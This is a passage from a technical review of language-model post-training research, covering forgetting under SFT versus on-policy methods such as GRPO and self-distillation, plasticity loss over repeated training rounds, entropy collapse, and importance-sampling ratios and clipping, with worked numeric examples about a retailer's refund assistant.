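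The usual intuition is then that SFT should forget less, because forward KL makes a model spread out to cover every peak of the target, while reverse KL lets it cover one peak and miss the others. Chen and colleagues tested this with one-dimensional bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The intuition held when the model was a single bell curve. Once each method had raised the model's overlap with the new curve by 0.9, overlap with the old curve had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

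They then gave the model two bell curves, one already on the old knowledge and one free to move. Forward KL stretched the free curve towards the new task and also drew probability away from the old task, which lost 0.12 of its overlap. Reverse KL moved the free curve across and left the other nearly intact. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like this two-curve model because it has many kinds of behaviour. This assumption is plausible, but the result depends entirely on it.

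### How fresh the responses must be

GRPO generates new responses at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues therefore tested an approximately on-policy form of SFT on two Qwen models. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts), the current model wrote new responses, a program kept the correct ones, and the model trained on those. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary SFT or higher, and forgetting was mild or absent.

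Training on responses collected only once, from the starting model, did not protect the model from forgetting. This is surprising because correct responses from the starting model are samples from the distribution that the refund calculation identifies as closest to that model. If closeness determines how much a model forgets, training on these responses should have caused almost no forgetting.

One possible reason is that a high learning rate and repeated passes over a fixed set of responses can make a model far more certain of those responses than it was before, which takes it well past the closest policy. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate from 1e-4 to 1e-5 reduced forgetting, although the model then learned less, even with more epochs. They also found that the relation between forgetting and KL divergence from the starting model did not always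 hold.

### Learning on-policy from examples

A developer often has good example responses but no reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a method for this case called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). In distillation, a student model learns to match the token probabilities of a teacher model. Here the student and the teacher start as the same model, but only the teacher sees the example. For each prompt x with an expert response c:

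1. The student reads only x and writes its own response y.
2. The teacher reads x, the expert response c and an instruction to answer in its own way. At each position in y, it gives a probability to every possible next token.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights φ move a small step towards the student's weights θ: φ ← αθ + (1 − α)φ, with α around 0.01 to 0.05 in the runs by Joshi and colleagues.

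The loss is

L(θ) = E_{y ∼ π_θ(· | x)} [ Σ_t KL( π_φ(· | x, c, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ) ],

where y_<t is the part of the student's response before position t. Suppose the assistant begins its reply to a refund request with "I'm sorry". The teacher has seen an example with a tool call, so after those words it gives more probability to steps that lead to a call, and the student learns from that difference. The teacher needs to stay slightly behind the student. When it stayed frozen, the student learned less, and when it was an exact copy of the current student, training diverged.

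Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues derive SDFT with the reverse KL divergence, but their experiments used the forward direction shown here because it worked better. This counts against the idea that the direction of the divergence explains why on-policy methods forget less. In practice, the feature SDFT shares with reinforcement learning is that the student generates the responses it trains on.

On tool use, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct solved 42% of the tasks by itself and all of them as the teacher, with the right example in its prompt. The perfect score is unsurprising because the prompt contained the answer, so the KL divergence from the starting model is a more useful measurement. It was 0.68 for the teacher and 1.26 for a model after ordinary SFT. The student therefore gets a target that solves the task and is fairly close to the starting model.

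In the main test of SDFT, one model was trained on chemistry, tool use and medical questions in turn. With SDFT it kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with SFT each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began. SDFT also taught new facts better. On questions about natural disasters that happened after the model's training, the SDFT version answered 89% entirely correctly, compared with 80% for SFT. On indirect questions that depended on the same facts, it scored 98%, compared with 80% for SFT.

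SDFT needs an estimated 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of SFT. It also depends on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3B model, but beat it by four points at 7B and seven at 14B. It was also hard to use SDFT to change a model's whole manner of responding, such as making a model reason at length when it had never done so. The same difficulty might arise with an assistant that has only ever answered in words.

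SDFT can still cause forgetting. *iSDFT* (2026), a follow-up, describes plain SDFT as the choice of maximum plasticity, because it pulls the student all the way to the teacher. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models the example as shifting the teacher's probability between old and new behaviour. If the example shifts too much probability away from the old behaviour, the student will copy that shift too.

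### Gentler fine-tuning closes much of the gap

Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-use experiment with the same 7B model and varied only the learning rate and batch size of SFT. With a learning rate of 5e-5 and batches of 64, SFT scored 67.35% on tool use, but the average over six older abilities fell from 64.97% to 54.26%. With a learning rate of 1e-5 and batches of 16, it scored 66.32% on tool use and 63.53% on the older abilities. SDFT scored slightly higher than this second setting on both, with 67.35% on tool use and 64.39% on the older abilities.

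The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is a single question. A developer who picks the setting with the highest new-task score would choose the harsher one, and would gain one correct answer on this test but lose an average of nine points elsewhere.

They also repeated part of the sequential test, training on chemistry and then on tool use. With a learning rate of 5e-5 throughout, the SFT model lost much of its chemistry skill while learning tool use, as the SDFT paper had reported. When they lowered the learning rate to 1e-5 and set the batch size to 16 for the tool-use stage only, the SFT model learned both skills and kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as the SDFT model did.

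To choose settings fairly, they add the change in new-task accuracy, Δ_L, to the change in average accuracy on old abilities, Δ_R, which is negative when the model forgets:

U = Δ_L + Δ_R

For each method, they pick the setting with the highest U on validation questions and report results on separate questions, except for the tool-use set, which was too small to split. Equal weights may not suit a retailer that cares more about its existing service than about refunds. It could instead use their alternative rule, which sets a limit on forgetting and picks the largest gain within it.

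Under the first rule, with nine older abilities in the average, SFT gained 34.6 points in chemistry and lost 1.4 on average on those abilities, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On tool use, both gained 28.5 and lost between two and three points. SDFT was clearly better on US bar exam questions, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. With forgetting limited to three points, SDFT gained 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT only 7.3. SDFT also avoided severe forgetting over a wider range of learning rates, and did less damage outside that range. A developer who can't do much tuning may find this worth the extra computation.

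However, SDFT is not reinforcement learning. For a direct comparison, Joshi and colleagues reran four of Chen's experiments with GRPO. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the new task, then the average change on other tasks, both in points.

| Model and new task | Harsh SFT | Gentle SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.34 / −33.00 | +12.13 / +0.55 | +11.95 / −1.22 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-following | +22.56 / −25.92 | +18.16 / −1.60 | +21.39 / −1.97 |
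| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.32 / −24.00 | +6.23 / −2.72 | +8.65 / −0.09 |
| Llama 1B, instruction-following | +26.25 / −20.77 | +24.61 / −3.88 | +21.60 / −0.26 |

With harsh SFT, GRPO's advantage on the other tasks is between 20 and 32 points. With gentle SFT, the advantage disappears for the 8B model and is at most 3.6 points for the 1B model. When the 1B model was trained on MMLU, though, GRPO still did better on both MMLU and the other tasks. The comparison may also understate GRPO, because SFT was tuned for a better setting while GRPO ran with settings close to Chen's.

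Chen and colleagues had reported that a lower learning rate stops SFT from learning enough. Batch size may explain the disagreement. The harsh SFT runs in the table used batches of 128. With a fixed number of epochs, batches of 16 allow eight times as many updates, so small steps can still add up to a useful change.

These results are harder to reconcile with *RL's Razor*, which also tried learning rates down to 1e-5 and batches as small as 16, and compared the best trade-offs instead of picking the highest new-task score. It found heavy forgetting at high chemistry accuracy for Qwen 2.5 at 3B, 7B and 14B. Joshi and colleagues used the same chemistry dataset and the same 7B model and found a setting with hardly any forgetting. They say they had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting in the SDFT paper and don't know why. Until someone finds the cause, neither result settles how much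 forgetting SFT must cause on these tasks.

Finding a gentle setting need not take many training runs. Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with batches of 16, then lowering the learning rate if old abilities fall by more than two points and raising it otherwise. This search took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, and came within 2.72 points of the best U on the bar exam.

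### Reinforcement learning forgets too

The comparisons so far involve one new task, or two or three in a row. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Implicit*, trained a 3B vision-language model on eight tasks in sequence. The first five were subject areas, from satellite images to finance. The last three were skills: reading text in images, mathematics and logic, and operating a graphical interface. Besides SFT and GRPO, they tested RLOO and ReMax, which compare each response's reward with a different baseline than GRPO does.

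| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average at the end | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.7 | 60.1 | 10.5 |
| ReMax | 64.7 | 53.0 | 12.7 |
| RLOO | 61.2 | 56.1 | 6.5 |
| GRPO | 60.4 | 54.7 | 6.0 |
| RAPO | 60.1 | 59.4 | 1.3 |

GRPO had lost only 0.5 points on average after the five subject areas, but 5.8 after mathematics. ReMax ended up forgetting more than SFT. All these reinforcement learning runs used on-policy responses and a KL penalty, so neither is enough to prevent forgetting when tasks differ a lot.

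Liu and colleagues' own method, RAPO, shrinks the updates from prompts whose sampled responses earn inconsistent rewards, and draws those prompts less often. It removed about 80% of RLOO's forgetting, but SFT still finished with the highest average because it had initially learned about ten points more on each task. A developer who needs the best final assistant might reasonably prefer SFT, despite its greater forgetting.

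Some of SFT's loss may also have been spurious forgetting, as in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues. SFT's average loss on earlier tasks fell from 39.4 points after training on mathematics to 10.5 after training on the next task, operating an interface.

It would help to know in advance which new tasks are likely to cause forgetting. Liu and colleagues measured how differently the model represents each pair of tasks internally and found that larger differences went with more forgetting (r = 0.78). But the correlation fell to 0.18 without one extreme pair, mathematics and satellite images.

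### A look inside the network

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, asked whether reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's internal machinery than SFT does. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, in Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. For chemistry questions, they identified the heads that affect the answer by replacing each head's activity with its activity on an altered question. In the starting model, 297 heads mattered, about half of the total. Of these, 52% still mattered after SFT, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning.

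Rojas Nunez and colleagues' model also forgot less after reinforcement learning than after SFT, even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger. This does not necessarily contradict *RL's Razor*, which relates forgetting to the divergence on prompts from the new task. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured the divergence on prompts for the old abilities. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

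That design also makes the head counts harder to interpret. Either reinforcement learning brought back heads that SFT had pushed out of use, or the search for important heads gives somewhat different results each time. The study used only one small model and one new task, which isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Does closeness matter, or the source of the data?

The research claims that a model forgets less when it stays close to its starting point on the new task. A separate claim is that the model must learn from its own responses to stay that close. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. For example, in the toy task in *RL's Razor*, the model trained with SFT on fixed oracle labels stayed close to its starting point and forgot the least.

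The gentle SFT runs of Joshi and colleagues learned from outside responses and forgot little, so the second claim does not hold as a general rule. The runs may well support the first claim, because small steps probably leave a model closer to where it began. But Joshi and colleagues did not test KL divergence as a warning sign. They tracked the size of the weight changes and the training loss, and neither predicted which runs would forget badly.

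Present evidence suggests that the KL relation is a useful rule of thumb with exceptions. It is strong in a toy network, weaker in 3B language models and, according to Chen and colleagues, sometimes absent. On-policy training seems to reliably keep a model close to the original without careful tuning, at least when the new task is not too different from the old ones.

An experiment to settle the question would train copies of one model on the same new task, using GRPO, ordinary SFT, or SFT on the starting model's own correct responses. Each method would get an equally wide search over learning rates and batch sizes. The researchers would then compare runs that learned the new task equally well, measuring forgetting and the KL divergence from the starting model on new-task prompts. If all the runs fell on one curve of forgetting against KL divergence, forgetting would depend on closeness to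 the starting model, and sampling from the model would be just one way to stay close. If GRPO still forgot less at the same divergence, on-policy data would have some further benefit. If some SFT runs moved far from the starting model without forgetting, KL divergence would not reliably predict forgetting.

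## Does a model become harder to train after many rounds?

Suppose the retailer's assistant learns refunds in spring, subscriptions in summer and a loyalty scheme in autumn. If it forgets, it starts giving wrong answers about deliveries. But it could also keep every old skill and still need more training to learn the loyalty scheme than it would have needed in spring, or never learn it as well as it would have then. Researchers call this decline in the ability to learn "loss of plasticity".

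### What changes inside the network

A neural network consists of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In many networks, a unit outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training makes the sum negative for every input, the unit becomes inactive. The gradients for its incoming weights are then also zero, so gradient descent can't reactivate it. A unit can also be active but nearly useless because its output always rises and falls with another unit's, which leaves the next layer with less varied features to build on.

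Weights also tend to grow during long training, which can slow learning. Many networks normalise the signals between layers, meaning they rescale them to a standard size. If normalisation follows a layer, multiplying that layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the gradient for those weights by 10. A plain gradient step is then ten times smaller on weights that are ten times larger, so its relative effect is a hundred times weaker. Optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the step size to recent gradients, remove only part of this slowdown.

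Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, observed all of these changes in small networks. In their main experiment, a network learned to tell apart photographs of two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, then did the same for thousands of other pairs in turn. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The tasks did not get harder, so falling accuracy on new pairs meant that the network was learning less well. Accuracy was as high as 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, the network did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some learning rates it did worse.

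A second experiment ruled out forgetting as the cause. An 18-layer network learned to classify 5 kinds of object, then 10, and eventually 100, with all the old images still in its training data. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images. Its advantage began to disappear after 40 kinds, and by 100 it was 5% less accurate.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that developers also use to train language models. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the robot adapted less and less well. Even with constant friction, its reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed.

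Their remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally gives one of the least-used units new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. This prevented the loss of learning ability in the image experiments and largely prevented it in the robot.

These networks only loosely resemble a deployed language model. They started from random weights, whereas an assistant starts each round with features from broad pretraining. The retailer will also run perhaps a dozen rounds rather than 2,000, and Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. However, the 18-layer network still lost plasticity even though it had normalisation and connections that skip layers, as language models do.

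### Language models lose plasticity slowly

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-style models with 5 to 314 million parameters, excluding vocabulary embeddings. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then on as much Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. It then repeated the cycle with fresh samples, up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

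All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while the 83M model improved until the seventh. The 314M model's score on the Vietnamese test improved by more than 1.5% before it started to worsen. A power law described when the decline began:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size multiplies T by only about 1.77. The formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, which is more than 20 times larger than any model in the experiment.

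Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. None of the internal measurements tracked the decline reliably. The 12M model lost the most plasticity, but its share of inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle. To judge plasticity, a developer therefore has to train a copy of the model on something new rather than inspect the network.

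### Long pretraining can make fine-tuning more damaging

Developers now pretrain even fairly small models for a long time. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the power law, its decline would have begun before its first alignment phase. Yet researchers routinely fine-tune it, so a model that has just begun to decline measurably is still far from being unable to learn.

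Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for teaching a model to be a helpful assistant. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower than the other on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. OLMo models with 7 billion weights showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens.

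The proposed cause is progressive sensitivity, which means that the same change to the weights does more harm after longer pretraining. Suppose a model's error after fine-tuning is

L = L₀ + ½ a δ²,

where L₀ is the error before fine-tuning, δ is how far the weights move and a is the sharpness, a measure of how steeply the error rises around the current weights. Let an early checkpoint have L₀ = 0.50 and a = 2, and a later one L₀ = 0.45 and a = 20. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1, the early checkpoint ends at 0.51 and the later one at 0.55. If it moves them by 0.05, they end at about 0.50 and 0.475, so the later checkpoint is still better.

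Springer and colleagues found this pattern in models of 15 to 90 million parameters, both after fine-tuning and after adding random noise to the weights. In some cases, choosing the best learning rate for the new task did not prevent the damage.

The OLMo-1B comparison is confounded because all its checkpoints came from one run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that models become sharper because of this fall. SmolLM3-3B had a constant learning rate for most of its pretraining, and its sharpness stayed level. When the rate started to fall, its sharpness rose quickly, and so did the loss of general ability after fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. In Springer's small models, the learning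 rate always fell to zero, but those pretrained for longer were still more sensitive. The number of tokens may therefore matter too, although a longer schedule also includes more steps at low rates.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat this as loss of plasticity, but Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic, because they pick up new features and lose old ones more easily. The difference affects what a developer should do. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate that still teaches the new task, since a model that changes too easily needs smaller steps. Smaller steps alone would probably make matters worse if the model has stopped learning well.

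### When a policy stops trying alternatives

Reinforcement learning can also stall because the model's samples become too similar. The usual measure of their variety is policy entropy, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions averaged over its own responses. Suppose the assistant can open a reply in four ways. If each has a probability of 0.25, the entropy is

H = −4 · 0.25 · ln 0.25 = 1.39.

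If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.17.

Suppose that only the fourth opening leads to a correct refund. GRPO compares responses within a group, so a group provides no training signal when all its responses earn the same reward. With 16 responses, the chance that at least one uses the fourth opening is 1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 99% for the spread-out policy and 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15% for the peaked one. If earlier rounds have left the assistant's policy this peaked on the other openings, about six groups in seven will provide no training signal for refunds.

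Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training unless they intervened, and that performance then levelled off. An empirical formula related the two:

R = −a · e^H + b,

where R is performance on the test tasks and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With made-up values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the spread-out policy would score 0.20 and the peaked one 0.48. The ceiling, at zero entropy, would be 0.50. The peaked policy has already used up nearly all the improvement available to it.

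Entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that were already likely, and rises when it reinforces rare ones. In Cui's runs, entropy mostly fell, because the likelier tokens also tended to earn higher rewards. Cui's two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrict updates on the tokens that contribute most to this fall. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the method's page in the documentation of an open-source training library, KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8 to 52.2 for Qwen2.5-32B. So the ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model.

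More entropy is not always better, though. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) compared GRPO runs at different entropy levels and found that mathematics performance suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too high. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, includes runs in which low entropy was a sign of productive learning, and another in which Clip-Cov did not prevent response length from collapsing later. Entropy is therefore best interpreted alongside scores on held-out tasks.

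A policy whose responses have become less varied on one use may still give varied responses on another. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on prompts from the subject being trained than on prompts from other subjects, though it fell on those too. A round of training on refunds could leave the assistant's responses somewhat less varied when training on the loyalty scheme begins.

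### Resetting the reference policy and the optimiser

The KL penalty can also hold back later training, because it tends to grow as the policy moves away from its fixed reference model. In the broken-kettle example, raising the probability of a tool call from 0.01 to 0.5 gave a divergence of 1.61, and raising it further to 0.9 would increase the divergence to 3.82. If the retrained assistant becomes the new reference, the divergence restarts at zero, and going from 0.5 to 0.9 raises it only to 0.37.

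NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used such resets in a long training run on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers did a hard reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving, replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clearing the optimiser's state, which includes its running averages of past gradients.

Training took place in eight consecutive runs. Near the end of the first, scores on programming problems dropped sharply. After a hard reset, the model resumed training with the same settings and continued to improve. The third run added instruction-following data and ended when the model began repeating answers without stopping. Later runs penalised responses that did not end properly, sampled more responses per prompt and allowed longer ones. By the end, the model had improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in coding. It also gained 54.8% on logic puzzles,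 partly from better formatting, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets.

This shows that a stalled run can sometimes continue from the same weights, but not how much the resets contributed to the final result, because the researchers also changed several other things along the way. A reset doesn't restore variety by itself, because it leaves the policy's weights, and therefore its entropy, unchanged. To preserve entropy, NVIDIA used a small KL penalty, looser limits on raising the probability of unlikely tokens, and a sampling temperature of 1.2, which flattens the probabilities. For the peaked policy above, that temperature would raise the chance of each rare opening from 1% to about 2%. In NVIDIA's tests, though, a higher temperature only delayed the collapse.

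However, each reset lets the policy move further from its original behaviour, so a developer who resets often should keep testing old abilities against the first checkpoint, not just the latest reference.

### Few tests cover successive alignment rounds

NVIDIA's eight runs only roughly resemble the retailer's situation, because most of them trained on the same kinds of problem. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues write that there are still few studies of plasticity loss in large language models trained on natural text. One study used models with more than a billion parameters but covered only eight tasks, which they think may be too few to show when the loss begins. Their own experiment repeated pretraining, not SFT and reinforcement learning. The evidence therefore doesn't show how many alignment rounds a current model can go through before it learns noticeably worse.

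The retailer could adapt their Vietnamese test to check whether its own assistant is becoming harder to train. It would set aside a small task that never enters the regular training data, such as using an invented tool for booking repairs. After each round, it would train a copy of the assistant on that task with a fixed budget, record how quickly the copy learns, and then delete it. It should try several learning rates, because a sharper model may just need smaller steps. If the copies learn more slowly each round at every learning rate, the assistant is probably losing plasticity.

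## Why does out-of-distribution data destabilise a reinforcement learning update?

A reinforcement learning update uses a sample of responses to estimate how a small change to the weights would change the average reward. The standard estimate assumes that the model being trained wrote those responses. If they came from another source, the estimate can be wrong about which changes would raise the reward, and the usual correction can make it so noisy that a few responses determine the whole update.

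### The policy gradient

For a single prompt x, the average reward is

J = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y),

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient is Σ_y ∇π(y | x) · r(x, y). Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every possible response. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so π · ∇log π can take the place of ∇π:

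∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)

This average over responses drawn from π is called the policy gradient, and a training program can estimate it by sampling. For each sampled response, the program finds the change in the weights that would make the response more likely and multiplies it by the reward. It then averages the results. Since log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, every token contributes to the gradient.

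The estimate is right on average but noisy (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). To reduce the noise, programs usually replace the reward with the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward for the prompt. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged when the samples come from the model itself, because ∇log π then averages to zero.

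The formula needs each response to count in proportion to its probability under the current model. Sampling from that model takes care of this automatically, but sampling from another source doesn't. Suppose a reward model gives a correct refund call 1 and a polite reply in words 0.5, and the retailer's assistant currently calls the tool 10% of the time. Suppose also that a single adjustable number θ controls the choice, with π(call) = σ(θ). The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.9 for a call and −0.1 for a reply in words. On the assistant's own samples, the average update to θ is

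0.1 · 1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.5 · (−0.1) = 0.045,

which makes calls more likely. Last year's version called the tool only 2% of the time. If the program uses its responses instead, the average is

0.02 · 1 · 0.9 + 0.98 · 0.5 · (−0.1) = −0.031.

The update now makes the better response less likely, because replies in words earn some reward and the sample contains many of them. Subtracting the sample's average reward of 0.51 would correct the update's direction, but its size would be 0.0098, about a fifth of what it should be.

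### Correcting for the source

The standard correction multiplies each response by its importance ratio,

w(x, y) = π(y | x) / b(y | x),

where b is the policy that wrote the response. It could be an earlier checkpoint, for example. In the average over b's responses, the b in the denominator cancels the frequency with which b produced each response, which leaves the original formula. In the example, a call gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.02 = 5 and a reply in words gets 0.9 / 0.98 ≈ 0.92, and the average update is 0.045 again.

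This works well for a choice between two responses. But a real response has many tokens, and its ratio is the product of their ratios. If each token is 1% more likely under the current policy, a response of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000. If each is 1% less likely, the weight is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004. The first response then counts about 500 million times as much as the second, although the two policies barely differ on any single token.

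Differences between the ratios can compound even when the ratios aren't all above 1 or all below 1. Suppose each token's ratio averages 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.1. Its mean square is then 1.01, so the mean square of the product over 1,000 tokens is again 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, while the average weight is still 1. Almost every response would have a weight near zero, and a very rare one would have an enormous weight. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the mean square of the product would be only about 2.5. *VESPO* (2026) describes the same exponential growth with length and calls it impractical to use whole-response weights without correction.

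### How many responses still count

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track this problem with the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

Eight responses with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 8. If one has a weight of 20 and the other seven each have a weight of 1, the ESS is 27² / 407 ≈ 1.8. Under mild conditions, the update is then about as noisy as if it had averaged 1.8 responses with equal weights.

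Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with responses from policies up to ten updates old. They capped the whole-response weights at 8, which had postponed collapse longer than the other caps and filters they tried. The effective sample size (ESS) still fell, and then the KL divergence between the two policies rose sharply and reward and test accuracy dropped abruptly. This order fits their view that noisy updates cause the collapse, but doesn't prove it. Part of their remedy is to make the learning rate proportional to the square root of the ESS. If the share of responses that effectively count falls from 90% to 10%, the learning rate falls to a third of its previous value.

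Even the ratios of single tokens can be more uneven than their average suggests. In a run with Qwen3-0.6B, *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the token-level ESS fell below 50% of the batch at step 11, when the average log-ratio was only −0.15. If the log-ratios had been normally distributed with that average, the ESS would have been 74%. Most ratios were close to 1, but a few were far from it. By step 40, 11% of tokens had a ratio below 0.5, compared with 28% under a normal distribution.

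An exact formula shows which responses are to blame. Suppose a program estimates the average of some quantity f under the current policy from M responses written by b. According to *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026), the variance of the estimate is

(1/M) · ( Σ_y π(y)² f(y)² / b(y) − (E_π[f])² ).

The dangerous responses are those that the assistant (π) gives often and the source (b) gave rarely. If the assistant calls the tool 10% of the time and the source called it once in 10,000 attempts, estimating how often the assistant calls it takes about 1,100 times as many samples from the source as from the assistant to reach the same precision.

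The same formula shows that outside data can also reduce noise. The ideal source produces each response in proportion to π(y) · |f(y)|, so the responses that matter most to the estimate appear more often than they would from the assistant. A log with more successful refunds than the assistant achieves could therefore help in principle, but only if the rest of the log resembled the assistant's own responses.

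### What clipping prevents and what it discards

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in many of the forgetting experiments, uses a ratio for each token and limits its effect. For every prompt, a policy b writes G responses, and response i with reward R_i gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R).

If two of eight refund attempts succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the successes get an advantage of +1.73 and the failures −0.58. Every token in a response shares that response's advantage. GRPO then maximises

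(1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t min( ρ_{i,t} · A_i , clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ),

averaged over prompts, sometimes with a KL penalty. Here T_i is the length of response i, and ρ_{i,t} is the probability of its token t under the current policy divided by its probability under b, given the same preceding tokens. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A common value for ε is 0.2.

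On the first update after new responses arrive, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. As the program reuses the batch, the ratios move away from 1. According to Lambert, a token stops contributing only when its advantage is positive and its ratio is above 1.2, or when its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 0.8. In both cases training has already moved the token's probability far enough in the intended direction, and clipping prevents the program from repeatedly pushing it further with the same batch.

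Clipping does not pull a token's probability back once it has moved too far, and updates on other tokens can move it further. Clipping also does not limit the update from a token with a negative advantage whose probability ratio has risen. At a ratio of 10, such a token has ten times the weight in the gradient that it had at the start, when the ratio was 1.

The signal clipping discards matters most for new behaviour. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before it stops contributing to the update, but one with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. If the opening token of a refund call starts at 0.01 and gains 20% with each fresh batch, it needs about 22 batches to reach 0.5. A large update can overshoot the limit, so the real number may be lower. Lambert warns that clipping can keep a model from learning rare but important tokens. One alternative, CISPO, caps the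 ratio but still lets every token contribute. Limiting ratios reduces variance but adds some bias, as *EPIC* (2026) notes, and this applies to CISPO too.

### One ratio per token or one per response

GRPO's token-level ratio avoids the enormous products by leaving most of the correction out. It accounts for how likely the current policy is to write token t after the preceding tokens, but not for how likely it is to write those preceding tokens in the first place. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, bound the resulting error by a factor of

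e^D − 1, where D = Σ_t |log ρ_t|.

If every token has a ratio of 1.01, the factor is about 0.1 for ten tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. This is only an upper bound, so the real error may be much smaller, but it shows why the approximation is safe only while the two policies stay close.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the ratios of the tokens up to and including t are multiplied together. This cumulative ratio fully corrects for the prefix (the tokens before t) and varies less than the whole-response ratio, which also includes the later tokens. GSPO, another variant of GRPO, gives every token the geometric mean of all the token ratios.

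The table compares these choices by the weight each puts on the 100th token of two artificial 1,000-token responses. In one response, every token has a ratio of 1.01. In the other, the first token has a ratio of 0.0001 and the rest have a ratio of 1.

| Type of ratio | Every ratio 1.01 | First ratio 0.0001, rest 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level (GRPO) | 1.01 | 1 |
| Geometric mean (GSPO) | 1.01 | 0.991 |
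| Cumulative | 2.7 | 0.0001 |
| Whole-response | 21,000 | 0.0001 |

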